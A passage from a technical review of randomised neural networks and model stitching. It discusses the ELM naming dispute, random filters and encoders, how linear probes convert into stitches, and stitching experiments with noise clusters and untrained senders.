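| RVFL | Σ βⱼ·g(wⱼ·x + bⱼ) + a·x |
| ELM | Σ βⱼ·g(wⱼ·x + bⱼ) |

The 1992 network adds a constant c, and the RVFL network adds direct links a·x from the inputs to the output. Wang and Wan (2008), in *Comments on "The Extreme Learning Machine"*, argued that the method didn't need a new name, citing Pao's work and a 1988 paper by Broomhead and Lowe. Broomhead and Lowe fixed the centres of radial units, which respond to inputs near a centre, and solved for the output weights with a pseudoinverse. Huang replied that they had randomised only the centres, not the widths, and had studied interpolation rather than approximating arbitrary functions.

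The argument resumed when Gelman (2015) published a letter from anonymous critics in *Pass the popcorn*. The critics said that the ELM was identical to the 1992 network without the constant and to the RVFL network without the direct links, and that its kernel version was identical to kernel ridge regression. Huang defended the ELM mainly on theoretical grounds. He wrote that Schmidt and colleagues had offered only experiments, and that the existing proof for RVFL networks relied on biases computed from the training data instead of drawn independently. By contrast, he said, ELM theory covers almost any nonlinear unit and shows that all of its parameters can be random. He also counted Rahimi and Recht's "random kitchen sinks" as a variant of the ELM.

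The critics seem to be right about the algorithm itself. For an ordinary sigmoid network, Huang's own formulas differ only by a constant or a linear term, so anything new must be in the proofs and the wider range of units. The dispute over names remains unresolved. Suganthan and Katuwal (2021) tried to identify the original independent works in *On the origins of randomization-based feedforward neural networks*, and *RVFL-X* (2025) lists the ELM as an RVFL network "without direct link". The direct links can matter in practice, though. *Randomized Neural Networks, Kernel Ridge Regression*, a web page on Suganthan's work, describes a study of 18 time series in which the links significantly improved forecasts.

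### Random convolutional filters

A unit in an ordinary ELM mixes all its inputs, whether or not they are related. Convolutional networks have some knowledge about images built in before any training. Each filter covers only a small patch, the network applies it at every position, and pooling combines the responses from neighbouring positions.

Jarrett, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2009) found in *What Is the Best Multi-Stage Architecture for Object Recognition?* that this design can work well without trained filters. On Caltech-101, a set of object photographs, one layer of random filters with pooling and a trained linear classifier reached 53% accuracy. Training the filters as well raised it to only 54.2%.

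*On Random Weights and Unsupervised Feature Learning* (Saxe, Koh and colleagues, 2011) explains how random filters can respond selectively to a pattern regardless of its position, in networks that pool by squaring the responses and adding them up. Suppose a filter covers two neighbouring pixels and has the random weights 0.9 and −0.4. On a uniform area where every pixel is 1, its response is always 0.5, or 0.25 after squaring. On fine stripes that alternate between 1 and −1, its response alternates between 1.3 and −1.3, or 1.69 after squaring. The pooled output is almost seven times as large for the stripes. Moving the stripes by one pixel leaves this output unchanged, because it only flips the signs of the responses and squaring removes the signs.

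Saxe and colleagues proved that, for any filter, the input that produces the largest pooled output among inputs of equal total strength is a regular wave at the filter's strongest frequency. Shifting the wave doesn't change the output. Both results are exact if the filter wraps around the edges of the pooled region and approximately true otherwise. A random filter with pooling therefore detects a particular kind of texture and tolerates small shifts, both of which are useful for recognising objects.

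They then tested 11 combinations of filter size, pooling size and spacing on greyscale versions of CIFAR-10 and NORB, a set of photographs of toys. On CIFAR-10, a linear classifier was right 28.2% of the time with raw pixels, 53.2% with the best random network and 59.5% with the best trained one. Again, random features provided about 80% of the improvement, although the trained networks had only a short final round of training with labels. Many trained networks did worse than random ones that had better filter and pooling sizes.

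To find out how much convolution contributes, Saxe and colleagues also drew a different random filter for each position. Average accuracy fell by 1.5 points on CIFAR-10 and 3.8 points on NORB, but these networks still easily beat the raw pixels. Sharing filters across positions therefore explains only a small part of the improvement. The rest presumably comes from the small filters, squaring, pooling and many features that both versions use.

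The gap between random and trained filters grew as networks got deeper. Saxe and colleagues used random weights to choose the architecture of a network with two convolutional stages. The trained network scored 73.1% on CIFAR-10, far above its score with random weights. Ordinary residual networks now exceed 90% on the same dataset. Huang also doubts that useful information can pass through two or more purely random layers. The theorems on random ReLU layers show that it can if the layers are wide enough, but his doubt seems reasonable for ordinary widths. If the sender had only random filters, a stitch could hardly achieve the small penalties that Bansal and colleagues measured between trained networks.

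### Random sentence encoders

A sentence encoder turns a sentence into a single vector, usually by combining vectors for its words. Wieting and Kiela used word vectors pretrained on large amounts of text and set the rest of the encoder's weights randomly. They trained only a logistic regression classifier on the resulting 4,096-dimensional sentence vectors.

"No Training Required: Exploring Random Encoders for Sentence Classification" tests three random encoders. The simplest multiplies each word vector by a random matrix and pools the results over the sentence, for instance by taking the maximum of each coordinate. This encoder needs a nonlinear step, such as the maximum, because a purely linear one could not make any new classes linearly separable. The second is an untrained LSTM, a network that reads the words in order and updates an internal state. The third, an echo state network, is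 a random recurrent network whose settings make the influence of earlier words fade gradually.

The comparison covered ten tasks, including judging the sentiment of film reviews and deciding whether one sentence follows from another. Eight of the scores are accuracies and two are correlations, here multiplied by 100. Pooling the 300-dimensional word vectors directly averaged 79.9. The best random encoder for each task averaged 82.9, and InferSent, an encoder trained on labelled sentence pairs, averaged 84.5. The random encoders also beat SkipThought, which took about a month to train, by 0.4 points on average, but SkipThought used older word vectors.

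Most of the performance was thus available from the word vectors alone, and these are not random. If "superb" and "excellent" have similar vectors, a classifier that has seen only one of them in training can still respond correctly to the other. A random encoder largely preserves this similarity, which was already present in the word vectors. Results like these show that an encoder needs little training when its inputs are already good, which is weaker than showing that random features are enough.

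Wieting and Kiela cite Cover's theorem as their motivation. When they increased the number of dimensions to 24,576, the random encoders improved on most tasks, but on some, accuracy fell again at the highest dimensions, probably because of overfitting.

Tests of individual properties show more clearly what training adds. These are the accuracies for three of them:

| Encoder | Which of 1,000 words occurs | Two neighbouring words swapped | Two clauses swapped |
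|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled word vectors | 87.5% | 50.0% | 53.8% |
| Random matrix | 97.1% | 49.8% | 54.1% |
| Random LSTM | 94.1% | 55.2% | 63.1% |
| Echo state network | 92.4% | 62.9% | 60.3% |
| InferSent (trained) | 93.5% | 57.3% | 65.8% |
| SkipThought (trained) | 79.9% | 69.4% | 68.9% |

The random matrix preserves the identity of the words best, but it discards their order, so its accuracy at detecting whether two words have been swapped is at chance level. Random recurrent networks recover some of the order because they process the words one by one. SkipThought does best on both order tests and worst on identifying words. The ten main tasks depend mostly on which words occur, so preserving word order improves scores on them very little. InferSent and SkipThought were also not the strongest encoders in 2019, and Wieting and Kiela mention newer ones that did better by training on several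 tasks at once.

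## How a linear readout becomes a working stitch

A linear probe outputs class scores, but a stitch must produce activations that the receiver's remaining frozen layers map to the correct class. Any linear probe can be converted algebraically into a stitch just before the receiver's last layer, with exactly the same accuracy, whatever representation the receiver has learned. At earlier layers, a similar conversion works only under extra conditions.

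### Copying a probe through the last layer

Suppose a linear probe on the sender computes the scores A·h(x) + a for K classes. The receiver's last layer is linear too. It takes a vector u of activations and computes the scores V·u + c, where V has one row per class. With a stitch in front of this layer, the scores are V(W·h(x) + b) + c. To make them equal to the probe's scores, choose

W = V⁺A and b = V⁺(a − c),

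where V⁺ is the pseudoinverse of V. If V has full row rank, meaning that no row is a combination of the others, then VV⁺ is the identity matrix and the stitched model's scores are

VV⁺(A·h(x) + a − c) + c = A·h(x) + a.

The two sets of scores agree on every input, so the stitched model also repeats the probe's mistakes.

For a small example, take a sender with two features that gives (2, 0) for cats, (0, 2) for dogs and (0, 0) for birds. The probe scores cats by 4h₁, dogs by 4h₂ and birds by a constant 4. The receiver has four units before its last layer. With semicolons between the rows of each matrix, the numbers are:

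- Probe: A = [4, 0; 0, 4; 0, 0] and a = (0, 0, 4)
- Receiver's last layer: V = [1, 1, −1, −1; 1, −1, 1, −1; 1, −1, −1, 1] and c = (0, 4, 0)

The rows of V are perpendicular and have squared length 4, so V⁺ = Vᵀ/4. The formulas then give W = [1, 1; 1, −1; −1, 1; −1, −1] and b = (0, 0, −2, 2).

| Image | Sender's features | Stitch's output | Scores (cat, dog, bird) | Receiver's own activations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
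| Cat | (2, 0) | (2, 2, −4, 0) | (8, 0, 4) | (0, 5, 0, 0) |
| Dog | (0, 2) | (2, −2, 0, 0) | (0, 8, 4) | (0, 0, 5, 0) |
| Bird | (0, 0) | (0, 0, −2, 2) | (0, 0, 4) | (0, 0, 0, 5) |

The last column shows what the intact receiver might produce, with one active unit per class. The stitch's output is very different and contains negative numbers, which ReLU units never produce, but the last layer still gives the right answers.

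Conversely, every stitched model of this kind is a linear probe, because its scores multiply out to (VW)·h(x) + (Vb + c). The best stitch and the best probe therefore have the same loss. If training finds them, the stitching penalty is the probe's error minus the intact receiver's error, whatever the receiver's representation. For example, a sender whose probe is wrong 8% of the time has a penalty of 2 percentage points with a receiver that is wrong 6% of the time, and −2 points with one that is wrong 10%.

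*Towards a Learning Theory of Representation Alignment* (2025) proves the same result for squared error. With linear output layers, the lowest stitching error equals the error of the sender's own best linear readout. The lemma has no condition on the rank of V, but it needs a condition of that kind, because if two rows of V were identical, no stitch could change the difference between those two classes' scores.

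Most image classifiers have enough units for V to have full row rank. ResNet-50, for instance, has 2,048 units before its thousand outputs. But training can bring V close to losing one rank. The derivatives of the cross-entropy loss with respect to the K scores sum to zero, so a plain gradient step leaves the sum of V's rows unchanged, while weight decay (a penalty on large weights) shrinks it. If the rows end up summing to zero and V has no other dependencies, the stitch reproduces the probe's scores up to a constant that is the same for every class, which doesn't change the softmax probabilities. Language models usually have far more possible output tokens than units, so a stitch can produce only those combinations of scores that the receiver's last layer allows.

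*What the Primary Lund Plane Omits* (2026) stitches two classifiers of particle jets, the sprays of particles that high-energy collisions produce, and treats the last depth as a special case. Stitching there, the paper notes, tests whether a linear map can re-encode a finished summary of the jet for another network's classifier, which is different from what stitching at earlier depths tests.

### One activation pattern per class

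At earlier layers, the tail is nonlinear and has no pseudoinverse. But a stitch can still pass on the class if the tail gives the right answer for at least one activation pattern per class. The pattern p_k for each class k can be, for instance, the receiver's activations g(x) for a photograph x that the receiver correctly classifies as k.

Now fit a linear probe whose target is 1 for the correct class and 0 for all others, and call its scores y₁(x), …, y_K(x). The stitch delivers the weighted sum

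s(x) = y₁(x)·p₁ + … + y_K(x)·p_K.

If P is the matrix with the patterns as its columns, then W = PA and b = Pa. The rank of W is at most K, because the stitch reduces its input to K scores. If the probe were perfect, the tail would receive the same pattern for every photograph of a dog, such as the pattern that one dog photograph produced in the intact receiver. The tail would then output "dog" every time, even if the two networks' representations had nothing else in common.

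In a fully connected network, W and b can produce any pattern, including the suitable ones. In other architectures, the stitch may be unable to produce a suitable pattern. In *What the Primary Lund Plane Omits*, for example, the stitch passes a single vector to layers that were trained on sequences of vectors. A stitch can fail in this way even when the sender and the receiver are the same network. When that study stitched networks to themselves, they kept between 29% and 99% of their original performance, depending on the depth.

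The probe is never perfect, so the tail must also give the right class for patterns near p_k. Least squares with an intercept makes the K scores add up to 1, because the targets do. For an image of class k, the stitch's error is then

s(x) − p_k = Σ yⱼ(x)·(pⱼ − p_k), summed over the other classes j.

Let D be the largest distance between two of the chosen patterns, and suppose the tail assigns everything within a distance r of p_k to class k. The answer is guaranteed to be right if the absolute values of the wrong classes' scores add up to less than r/D. With ten classes and r = D/4, this condition holds when the nine wrong scores average less than about 0.028 in absolute value. This is a worst-case bound, since errors in different directions partly cancel.

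Stitches at early layers may need to be very accurate, because even a slight mismatch passes through many more layers. Mai and colleagues trained stitches between DINOv2 and SigLIP 2 by direct matching, and the results were within a distance of about 0.001 of the receiver's activations at the joined layer. This gap had grown substantially by the final layer, most of all for early stitches.

*Towards a Learning Theory of Representation Alignment* gives a bound for nonlinear tails. If the tail never magnifies a distance by more than a factor κ, the receiver's own squared error is R, and the best linear stitch misses the receiver's activations by a mean squared distance E, then the theorem bounds the stitched model's squared error by

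R + κ²E + 2κ√(E·R).

The proof also works with p_k as the target instead of the receiver's activations. E is then the error in predicting the correct class's pattern, and R is the tail's error on the K patterns. The inequality therefore covers both a stitch that translates the whole representation and one that passes on only the class. The paper remarks that networks with similar representations can be stitched, but that networks that can be stitched need not have similar representations. The bound is also loose for deep tails, because ten layers that each double distances give κ = 1,024.

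It is not enough for the probe to give the correct class the highest score. Suppose the patterns for three classes are the points 0, 1 and 2 on a line, and the tail picks the class of the nearest one. For an image of class 1, the probe gives the scores 0.5, 0.05 and 0.45. The probe is right, but the stitch delivers

0.5·0 + 0.05·1 + 0.45·2 = 0.95,

which the tail assigns to class 2, the class with the lowest score. A linear stitch cannot sharpen the scores first, as softmax would. This failure depends on where the patterns lie. If they were perpendicular and equally long, the nearest one would always belong to the class with the highest score.

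Tight class clusters with linearly independent centres avoid the problem, because a linear map can send each centre exactly to its pattern. This isn't guaranteed for loosely separated classes, so at these layers the rival explanation requires more than linear separability. The task is also easier with fewer classes, because the stitch needs fewer patterns. Smith and colleagues found this effect of class number when they stitched artificial clusters into ImageNet classifiers.

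### What a 1×1 convolution can pass on

If zᵢ is the sender's vector of channel values at position i of the grid, a 1×1 stitch delivers

uᵢ = W·zᵢ + b

at that position, with the same W and b everywhere. The last stage of the ResNet-18 that Bansal and colleagues used on CIFAR-10 has 512 channels on a 4×4 grid, or 8,192 numbers in all. An unrestricted affine map between two such lists would have about 67 million parameters, while the 1×1 stitch has 262,656.

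The restriction is even tighter at the start of the network, where a 1×1 stitch has only 4,160 parameters and applies the same weights at every position. A hyperplane over the full first-stage activations has a separate weight for every channel at every position, which makes 65,536 weights for 64 channels on a 32×32 grid. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, so if their activations are linearly independent, Cover's theorem guarantees that such a hyperplane can realise any labelling of them.

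Flattened activations can be linearly separable even when a 1×1 stitch fails. Suppose a layer has one channel and two positions, with values (1, 0) for one class and (0, 1) for the other. Subtracting the second value from the first separates the classes. A 1×1 stitch with weight w and bias b maps the two pairs to (w + b, b) and (b, w + b). If the receiver's tail starts by averaging over positions, both classes become w/2 + b, and no choice of w and b can separate them. A tail that starts with a filter comparing neighbouring positions can still separate them. The stitch therefore works only if the class is readable at individual positions or the receiver can recover it by combining several positions.

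If the class is readable in the same way at every position, the stitch delivers the same channel vector everywhere. The receiver's own activations for a dog photograph vary from place to place, so they can no longer serve as p_k. The stitch then works only if, for each class, there is a uniform pattern that the tail assigns to that class, which is not guaranteed. Such patterns seem to exist in at least some digit classifiers. Smith and colleagues stitched a network that had seen only plain colour patches into one of these classifiers at every stitching position they tried, and the activations for a plain patch should be nearly uniform except around the border.

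Residual networks average over positions before the last layer, which lets the receiver gather information across them. An affine map gives the same result whether it is applied before or after averaging, because the mean of W·zᵢ + b is W times the mean of zᵢ, plus b. A 1×1 stitch just before the averaging step can therefore copy any probe that uses the sender's averaged channels. Nonlinear layers between the stitch and the averaging step break this equality. Stitches between transformers raise a similar issue, because researchers usually apply one affine map to every token and let the receiver's attention layers combine the tokens.

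Success in stitching clustered random noise can depend heavily on the receiver. Suppose the representation has 64 channels on a 7×7 grid, and each of ten classes has its own random centre. To turn these centres into ten chosen activation maps, the stitch would have to match 490 target values in each output channel, one per class and position, with only 65 parameters. In general it can only produce maps that differ between classes in some way, and the tail has to turn those differences into the right answers. Smith and colleagues suggest this may be why noise was sometimes hard to stitch into an early layer of VGG19, a network without skip connections. Its grid at that layer has 21 times as many positions as the comparable grid in their ResNet-18.

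Bansal and colleagues regard the 1×1 restriction as a strength. Shuffling the pixels of a representation in the same way for every image would not reduce the accuracy of a linear probe trained on the flattened activations, or change similarity measures that ignore rotations, but a 1×1 stitch could not undo it. A successful stitch therefore provides some information about spatial layout, at least when the tail depends on it. Between two trained ResNet-18s, larger stitch filters of up to 9×9 positions hardly changed the test error, so the restriction made little practical difference.

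The restriction also makes label-passing less plausible at early layers, where a single position depends on a few neighbouring pixels. Those pixels are rarely enough to tell whether the photograph shows a cat or a dog.

### Why linearity does not prevent learning

Bansal and colleagues anticipated the objection that a powerful enough stitch could learn to turn any representation into any other. To address it, they kept the stitch simple, for instance linear, and checked that an untrained sender gives a high penalty.

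A linear stitch has many more parameters than a linear probe, however. An affine map from 512 units to 512 units has 512² + 512 = 262,656 parameters, while a ten-class probe on the same units has 10·512 + 10 = 5,130. When the stitch sits just before the last layer, its extra parameters don't let the stitched model compute anything the probe can't. Reproducing the probe's scores imposes 5,130 equations on the stitch, which leaves 257,526 dimensions in which W and b can vary without changing any output.

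Translating into the receiver's code, by contrast, would mean getting all 512 activations right for every image. If the sender's features vary in all 512 dimensions, this requirement would determine every parameter of the stitch. Task-loss matching gives the translation the same loss as any other stitch with the same outputs. Without weight decay, gradient descent leaves the part of W that V maps to zero at its starting value, because the gradient with respect to W is Vᵀ times another matrix. If training starts from the direct-matching solution, as it did for Csiszárik and colleagues' most stable results, some of the finished stitch's resemblance to a translation may come from the starting point.

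Hernandez and colleagues also hypothesised that stitches produce a different representation from the one the receiver normally gets, but one that gives similar results. *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity* later confirmed that stitched activations often fall outside the receiver's usual range. In an especially clear case, Smith and colleagues stitched a digit classifier to itself but shifted the labels by one, so that a 7 counted as an 8. A correct stitch from a network to itself would change nothing, but at later layers the stitch learned the shifted labels.

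At earlier layers, a stitch can do even more than a probe, because the receiver's nonlinear units come after it. Suppose the receiver's next layer computes ReLU(U·u + e). With the stitch in front, it computes

ReLU(UW·h(x) + Ub + e).

If U has full row rank, UW can be any matrix and Ub + e any vector, so training the stitch is exactly as flexible as retraining the receiver's next layer from scratch. The stitch is less flexible with convolutional layers, because a 1×1 stitch applies the same channel map at every position under a filter. Bansal and colleagues point out that a stitch can merge with the neighbouring layer, so the hybrid has the same architecture as the original networks. They reject full fine-tuning as a way to compare networks because it could succeed however poor the sender's representation is, but stitching has a milder form of the same problem.

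This flexibility lets a stitched model separate the two XOR classes even though no linear probe on the sender can. Suppose the sender passes on the corners (±1, ±1) unchanged, and the receiver's tail computes ReLU(u₁) + ReLU(u₂). With the stitch u₁ = x₁ + x₂, u₂ = −x₁ − x₂, the tail outputs |x₁ + x₂|, which is 2 when the inputs match and 0 when they differ.

Real stitches also pick up new information. When Smith and colleagues stitched a network to itself, its accuracy rose from 97.8% to 99.5%, probably because the background colours matched the digits in the images used to train the stitch but not in those used to train the network. Athanasiadis and colleagues tested for this problem by adding class-revealing pixel patterns to CIFAR-10 images. They describe ordinary stitching as prone to exploiting cues that are new to both networks, and report that their method greatly reduces the problem.

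Because the stitch is linear, a low penalty just before the last layer guarantees that the labels are linearly decodable from the sender. At earlier layers, a linear stitch can be too weak. Between layer 2 of DINOv2 and SigLIP 2, Mai and colleagues got 51.7% accuracy with a two-layer stitch but only 26.1% with a linear one. In the opposite direction, the two-layer stitch reached 53.8% and the linear one 50.3%. A third type, which could also mix information between image patches, was the most flexible of the three but often did worse than the two-layer stitch.

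The check with an untrained sender shows that a stitch cannot make up for every bad representation. But stitches that pass on labels should also fail when a deep random network has made the labels hard to read. Before the last layer, the high penalty of an untrained sender is just the high error of a linear probe. The check would be evidence against label-passing only if a sender had easily readable labels and still could not be stitched.

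Bansal and colleagues define the penalty by the best stitch in the allowed family, so in theory a label-passing stitch only has to exist, though in practice training has to find it. When the stitch is placed just before the last layer, training it is a convex problem, so gradient descent cannot get stuck in a poor local minimum. This is not guaranteed at earlier layers. Csiszárik and colleagues trained the same stitch from 50 random starting points and 50 least-squares ones. Training from the random starts sometimes got stuck, while the least-squares starts did consistently well. They therefore treat the measured accuracy as a lower bound.

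### Penalties, rank limits and rotations

The usual constraints on the stitch tend to favour label-passing rather than rule it out. With weight decay, for example, if the stitch sits just before the last layer, V⁺A has the smallest sum of squared entries of all the matrices W that give a particular set of scores. Weight decay therefore removes whatever else the stitch carries over from the sender, including anything that would make it a better translation. A strong penalty does hurt senders whose labels can only be read with very large weights, such as the barely separable random features in some of the proofs on random ReLU layers. The penalty can therefore distinguish senders by how large the weights must be to read their labels, but not by whether they share a code with the receiver.

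A limit on the rank of W has a similar effect. With ten classes, passing on the label takes a rank of at most ten, or nine if the scores always add up to 1. Limiting a 512-unit stitch to rank nine would rule out almost any detailed translation, but the stitch could still pass on the label. Even rank two can be enough if the classes form tight clusters. If the ten classes have directions 36° apart around a circle, and the stitch passes on only the two coordinates of the image's direction, the correct class gets a score of 1 and its neighbours get 0.81. The correct class still scores highest, though by a small margin.

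Rank limits are more useful as a measurement. If accuracy stops improving once the rank reaches about K, the receiver may be using only the class. If it keeps improving well beyond that, the receiver is probably using more than the class. Csiszárik and colleagues compared ranks of 4, 8 and 16 in a ten-layer network trained on CIFAR-10. At each rank, task-loss matching beat the least-squares fit. Least squares keeps the directions that account for most of the variation in the activations, which aren't always the ones that matter for the answer. The result is consistent with label-passing, but also with a partial translation that keeps the most useful features.

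An L1 penalty, which adds up the absolute values of the entries of W, pushes most of them to zero. A sparse W would suit two networks with the same units in a different order, because each output would need only one input. But a sparse matrix can also carry class labels if the sender has one clear unit per class. Csiszárik and colleagues found that direct matching lost accuracy sharply once 80% to 90% of the entries were zero, while task-loss matching still worked. Smith and colleagues could stitch networks that used different cues even under an L1 penalty.

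Allowing only rotations and reflections is a stricter test, because these maps preserve all distances and so cannot collapse every dog photograph into one pattern. They can still pass on labels when the stitch is just before the last layer. A rotation in 512 dimensions has 130,816 free parameters, and some rotation or reflection Q satisfies VQ = A whenever the rows of A have the same lengths and angles as the rows of V. Q then maps the sender's other features to directions that don't affect V's output. At earlier layers, those features would also affect the tail's output, so a rotation that works there is better evidence of a shared geometry. Csiszárik and colleagues found that rotations fitted by direct matching did as well as unrestricted least squares only at later layers, where differences between classes probably account for much of the variation.

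## Stitching experiments with random noise and untrained networks

If a stitch needs only readable labels from the sender, it should work even when the sender has learned nothing. Smith and colleagues tested this by replacing the sender's activations with clusters of random numbers, which stitched almost perfectly to trained classifiers at late layers. Bansal and colleagues had earlier used a real network with its initial random weights as the sender, and it stitched badly at late layers. Label-passing can account for both results, because labels are easy to read from tight clusters and hard to read from the last layers of a deep untrained network.

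### Clusters of noise instead of a sender

Smith and colleagues defined the centre of each class by drawing a random number between 0 and 1 for every activation at the cut. They made each example by adding independent Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to every number, then clipping the results to between 0 and 1. They used no images or sender network. The stitch was the usual 1×1 convolution, with batch normalisation before and after it to rescale each channel to a standard mean and spread.

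The first receivers were ResNet-18 networks that classify digits, with ten clusters standing in for the ten digits. The stitched models were at least as accurate on the noise as the intact receivers were on digits. For a harder test, Smith and colleagues made a thousand clusters and stitched them into a ResNet-50 that had learned to classify ImageNet photographs. The intact network is right on 76.13% of photographs. The table gives the accuracy on noise at each cut, along with the size of the activations in a standard ResNet-50 and the distance between two typical centres, measured in standard deviations of the noise:

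| Cut before | Accuracy | Channels | Positions | Distance between centres |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block 1 | 4.77% | 64 | 56×56 | 1,830 |
| Block 2 | 4.11% | 256 | 56×56 | 3,660 |
| Block 3 | 96.59% | 512 | 28×28 | 2,590 |
| Block 4 | 100% | 1,024 | 14×14 | 1,830 |
| Average pooling | 100% | 2,048 | 7×7 | 1,290 |
| Final layer | 100% | 2,048 | 1×1 | 185 |

From the third cut on, a photograph classifier needs only a linear map to classify a thousand clusters of random noise almost without error. Nothing in the noise could match a code in the receiver, so these stitches can only be passing on labels, much as in the construction with one activation pattern per class. However, tight clusters are easier to tell apart than photographs, so the 100% accuracy doesn't mean that the noise is a better representation than the receiver's own.

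The result also held with a newer set of ResNet-50 weights, which has a baseline accuracy of 80.86%. Stitching from the noise reached 99.8% accuracy at the third cut after three passes through the data. Fewer clusters made the task easier, and with two clusters the stitched ImageNet classifier reached 100% within one pass.

### Why noise failed at the early cuts

Smith and colleagues expected the clusters to be separable because they have so many dimensions, but did not verify it. We can estimate the separation from the construction. Two independent random numbers between 0 and 1 have an average squared difference of 1/6. In their ResNet-18, the representation before the second block has 64 channels on a 7×7 grid, or 3,136 activations, so two centres are about

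√(3,136/6) ≈ 22.9

apart. The noise has a standard deviation of 0.1 in every direction, so the centres are about 229 standard deviations apart. A hyperplane halfway between them is 114 standard deviations from each, and the noise will never carry an example across it.

The same calculation gives the distances in the ResNet-50 table. The centres are farthest apart at the second cut, where the stitch failed, and closest at the last cut, where it was perfect. A lack of linear separability therefore cannot explain the early failures.

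The 1×1 stitch is a better explanation, because it applies the same transformation at every position, while a noise cluster has a different random vector at each one. At the first cut, specifying a full activation map for each of the thousand classes would set about 3.1 million target values per output channel, and each channel has only 65 adjustable parameters. At the last cut, each channel has 1,000 target values and 2,049 parameters, so a stitch can produce any patterns required. A stitch can still work without being able to set every value independently. At the third cut, 513 parameters per channel were enough for 96.59% accuracy despite 784,000 target values.

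The number of positions probably also matters because convolutional networks apply the same filters across the whole image and eventually average the responses. All noise clusters contain the same mixture of local patterns, apart from chance differences. In an average over n positions, these differences are about 1/√n as large as the variation between positions, which is 1/56 at the first two cuts, 1/28 at the third and 1/7 just before pooling. The early layers of a photograph classifier may not preserve such small differences.

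The VGG19 results partly support this explanation. At an early cut with 64 channels and 1,024 positions, the centres are more than a thousand standard deviations apart. The accuracy of the worst noise stitch there ranged from 40% to 80%, depending on the starting weights. This variation also suggests that training was part of the problem, and Smith and colleagues suspect that slightly longer training might have made the early ImageNet cuts work.

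There is independent evidence that early stitches are hard to train. Mai and colleagues trained an early stitch between DINOv2 and SigLIP 2 using only the task loss, and it was only about half as accurate as a linear probe of DINOv2 alone. They attribute the failure to the many frozen layers the error signal has to cross to reach the stitch. Existing results cannot show how much of the failure of early stitches on noise comes from the stitch's limits and how much from its training.

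### Wider clusters

To test whether clustering explains good stitching, Smith and colleagues increased the noise around the centres. They did this at the cut before the third block of ResNet-18, with one receiver that classifies digits (MNIST) and one that classifies plain colours:

| Standard deviation of noise | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.99 | 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digit receiver | 99.7% | 97.3% | 96.4% | 96.0% |
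| Colour receiver | 99.8% | 97.8% | 96.3% | 96.6% |

They interpret the drop as a loss of separability. The noise does reduce separability, but too little to explain the drop. A standard ResNet-18 has 128 channels on a 4×4 grid at this cut, or 2,048 activations. With a noise level of 1.0, the centres are still 18.5 standard deviations apart. Clipping the values to between 0 and 1 reduces both the noise and the differences between the centres, which lowers the separation to about 16 standard deviations. A hyperplane halfway between two centres would then make fewer than one error in a trillion, yet the stitched model was wrong 4% of the time.

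At a single position, by contrast, the centres are only about four standard deviations apart, so even the best linear readout of one position would make frequent mistakes. A linear readout can separate the classes nearly perfectly only if it combines all 16 positions with different weights for each. A 1×1 stitch cannot do that, so the receiver has to combine the positions using filters that developed for other patterns. The drop therefore seems to reflect the restricted stitch and how much noise the receiver's tail can tolerate. Fitting an unrestricted linear probe to the same noise would be a simple test.

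The experiment still shows that a stitch works better when the clusters are tighter. The classes remain linearly separable throughout, so the experiment does not test what happens when they aren't.

### Trained senders without the relevant information

Noise clusters are artificial, and a real sender might behave differently. In the earlier experiment with coloured digits, shape information could have passed through a sender that used only colour. Smith and colleagues ruled this out by removing the digits. They trained the sender to classify plain patches of colour, and trained and tested the stitch on such patches too. The receiver had learned to classify grey digits, on which it scored 99.0%. At every cut, the hybrid classified the colours with 100% accuracy, using the receiver's ten digit outputs as colour labels.

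Results like these also weaken the idea that a sender is better than the receiver if it raises accuracy, because two networks can each raise the other's accuracy, and each one's early layers would then count as better than the other's. On the coloured digits whose backgrounds match their classes, the network trained on digits with random backgrounds scored 97.8% alone and 99.9% with the first layers of the plain-colour network. The plain-colour network scored 68.6% alone and 98.5% with the first layers of the digit network.

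Stitching a network to itself with shifted labels shows where a stitch can rename classes. For plain colours, the shift sometimes worked perfectly before the first block. For grey digits, it worked at later cuts but always lost some accuracy at early ones. When Smith and colleagues tried all ten shifts on one network, every shift except zero gave a similar curve. They suspect that the digits are less evenly clustered at early layers. If a linear stitch at an early cut can pass on a 7 as a 7 but cannot turn it into an 8, an ordinary stitch there is probably passing on something more detailed than a label.

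A sparsity penalty did not prevent label-passing. Smith and colleagues added λ times the sum of the absolute stitch weights to the loss, and stitched a network that names background colours either to one that names digits or to itself. With λ = 0.01, the penalty already dominated the loss, but accuracy stayed at 99.9% or higher at all six cuts for both pairs. With λ = 0.1, the results were:

| Stitch | Cut 1 | Cut 2 | Cut 3 | Cut 4 | Cut 5 | Cut 6 |
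|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour network to digit network | 96.1% | 99.1% | 99.8% | 60.0% | 66.1% | 99.9% |
| Colour network to itself | 98.7% | 93.1% | 88.2% | 85.7% | 23.1% | 89.0% |

The self-stitch did worse than the stitch between different networks at four of the six cuts, even though it should suit a sparsity penalty especially well, since copying each channel takes only one nonzero weight. With λ = 1, both pairs mostly failed. No penalty strength in this experiment separated a shared code from label-passing.

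With natural images, the sender's own accuracy was a good predictor of the stitched network's accuracy. One network was trained on ordinary ImageNet images, which favours texture, and the other on versions with misleading textures, which favours shape. With the ordinary network as sender and ordinary photographs as the data, accuracy rose from 58.4% at the first cut to 74.3% at the last, close to the sender's own 76.1%. With the shape-trained network as sender and the altered images as the data, it rose from 10.6% to 49.2%, compared with the sender's own 56.2%. This is what one would expect if the stitch before the final layer is a linear probe of the sender. When an ImageNet network was stitched into a birdsong recogniser, the hybrid classified ten kinds of photographs with 88.4% accuracy at the last cut, compared with the recogniser's 78.0% on birdsong.

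Something similar is possible with autoencoders, which compress an image into a short vector and then reconstruct it. Smith and colleagues joined an encoder for pictures of clothing to a decoder for digits, and trained the stitch to turn each kind of clothing into a particular digit. The decoder produced recognisable but blurry digits. The target for each picture was a randomly chosen image of the matching digit, so the best the stitch could do was produce something like the average image of that digit.

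### Untrained networks as senders

Bansal and colleagues joined an untrained sender to a trained receiver of the same design to check that the stitch was not learning the task by itself. They used ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and ResNet-50 on ImageNet. The penalty was high and grew with depth, and they concluded that "stitching is not learning". CKA, a measure of geometric similarity between two representations, showed the same trend.

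This shows that a linear stitch and a frozen tail cannot make up for many random layers when the task is to classify photographs. But the penalty for an untrained sender was low at the earliest cuts, so a low penalty there is poor evidence that two trained networks have learned the same features. It is also poor evidence of label-passing, because the class of a photograph is hard to read at that depth. The random layers presumably preserve enough of the image for the trained tail to use.

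Smith and colleagues repeated the check with simpler images and got mixed results:

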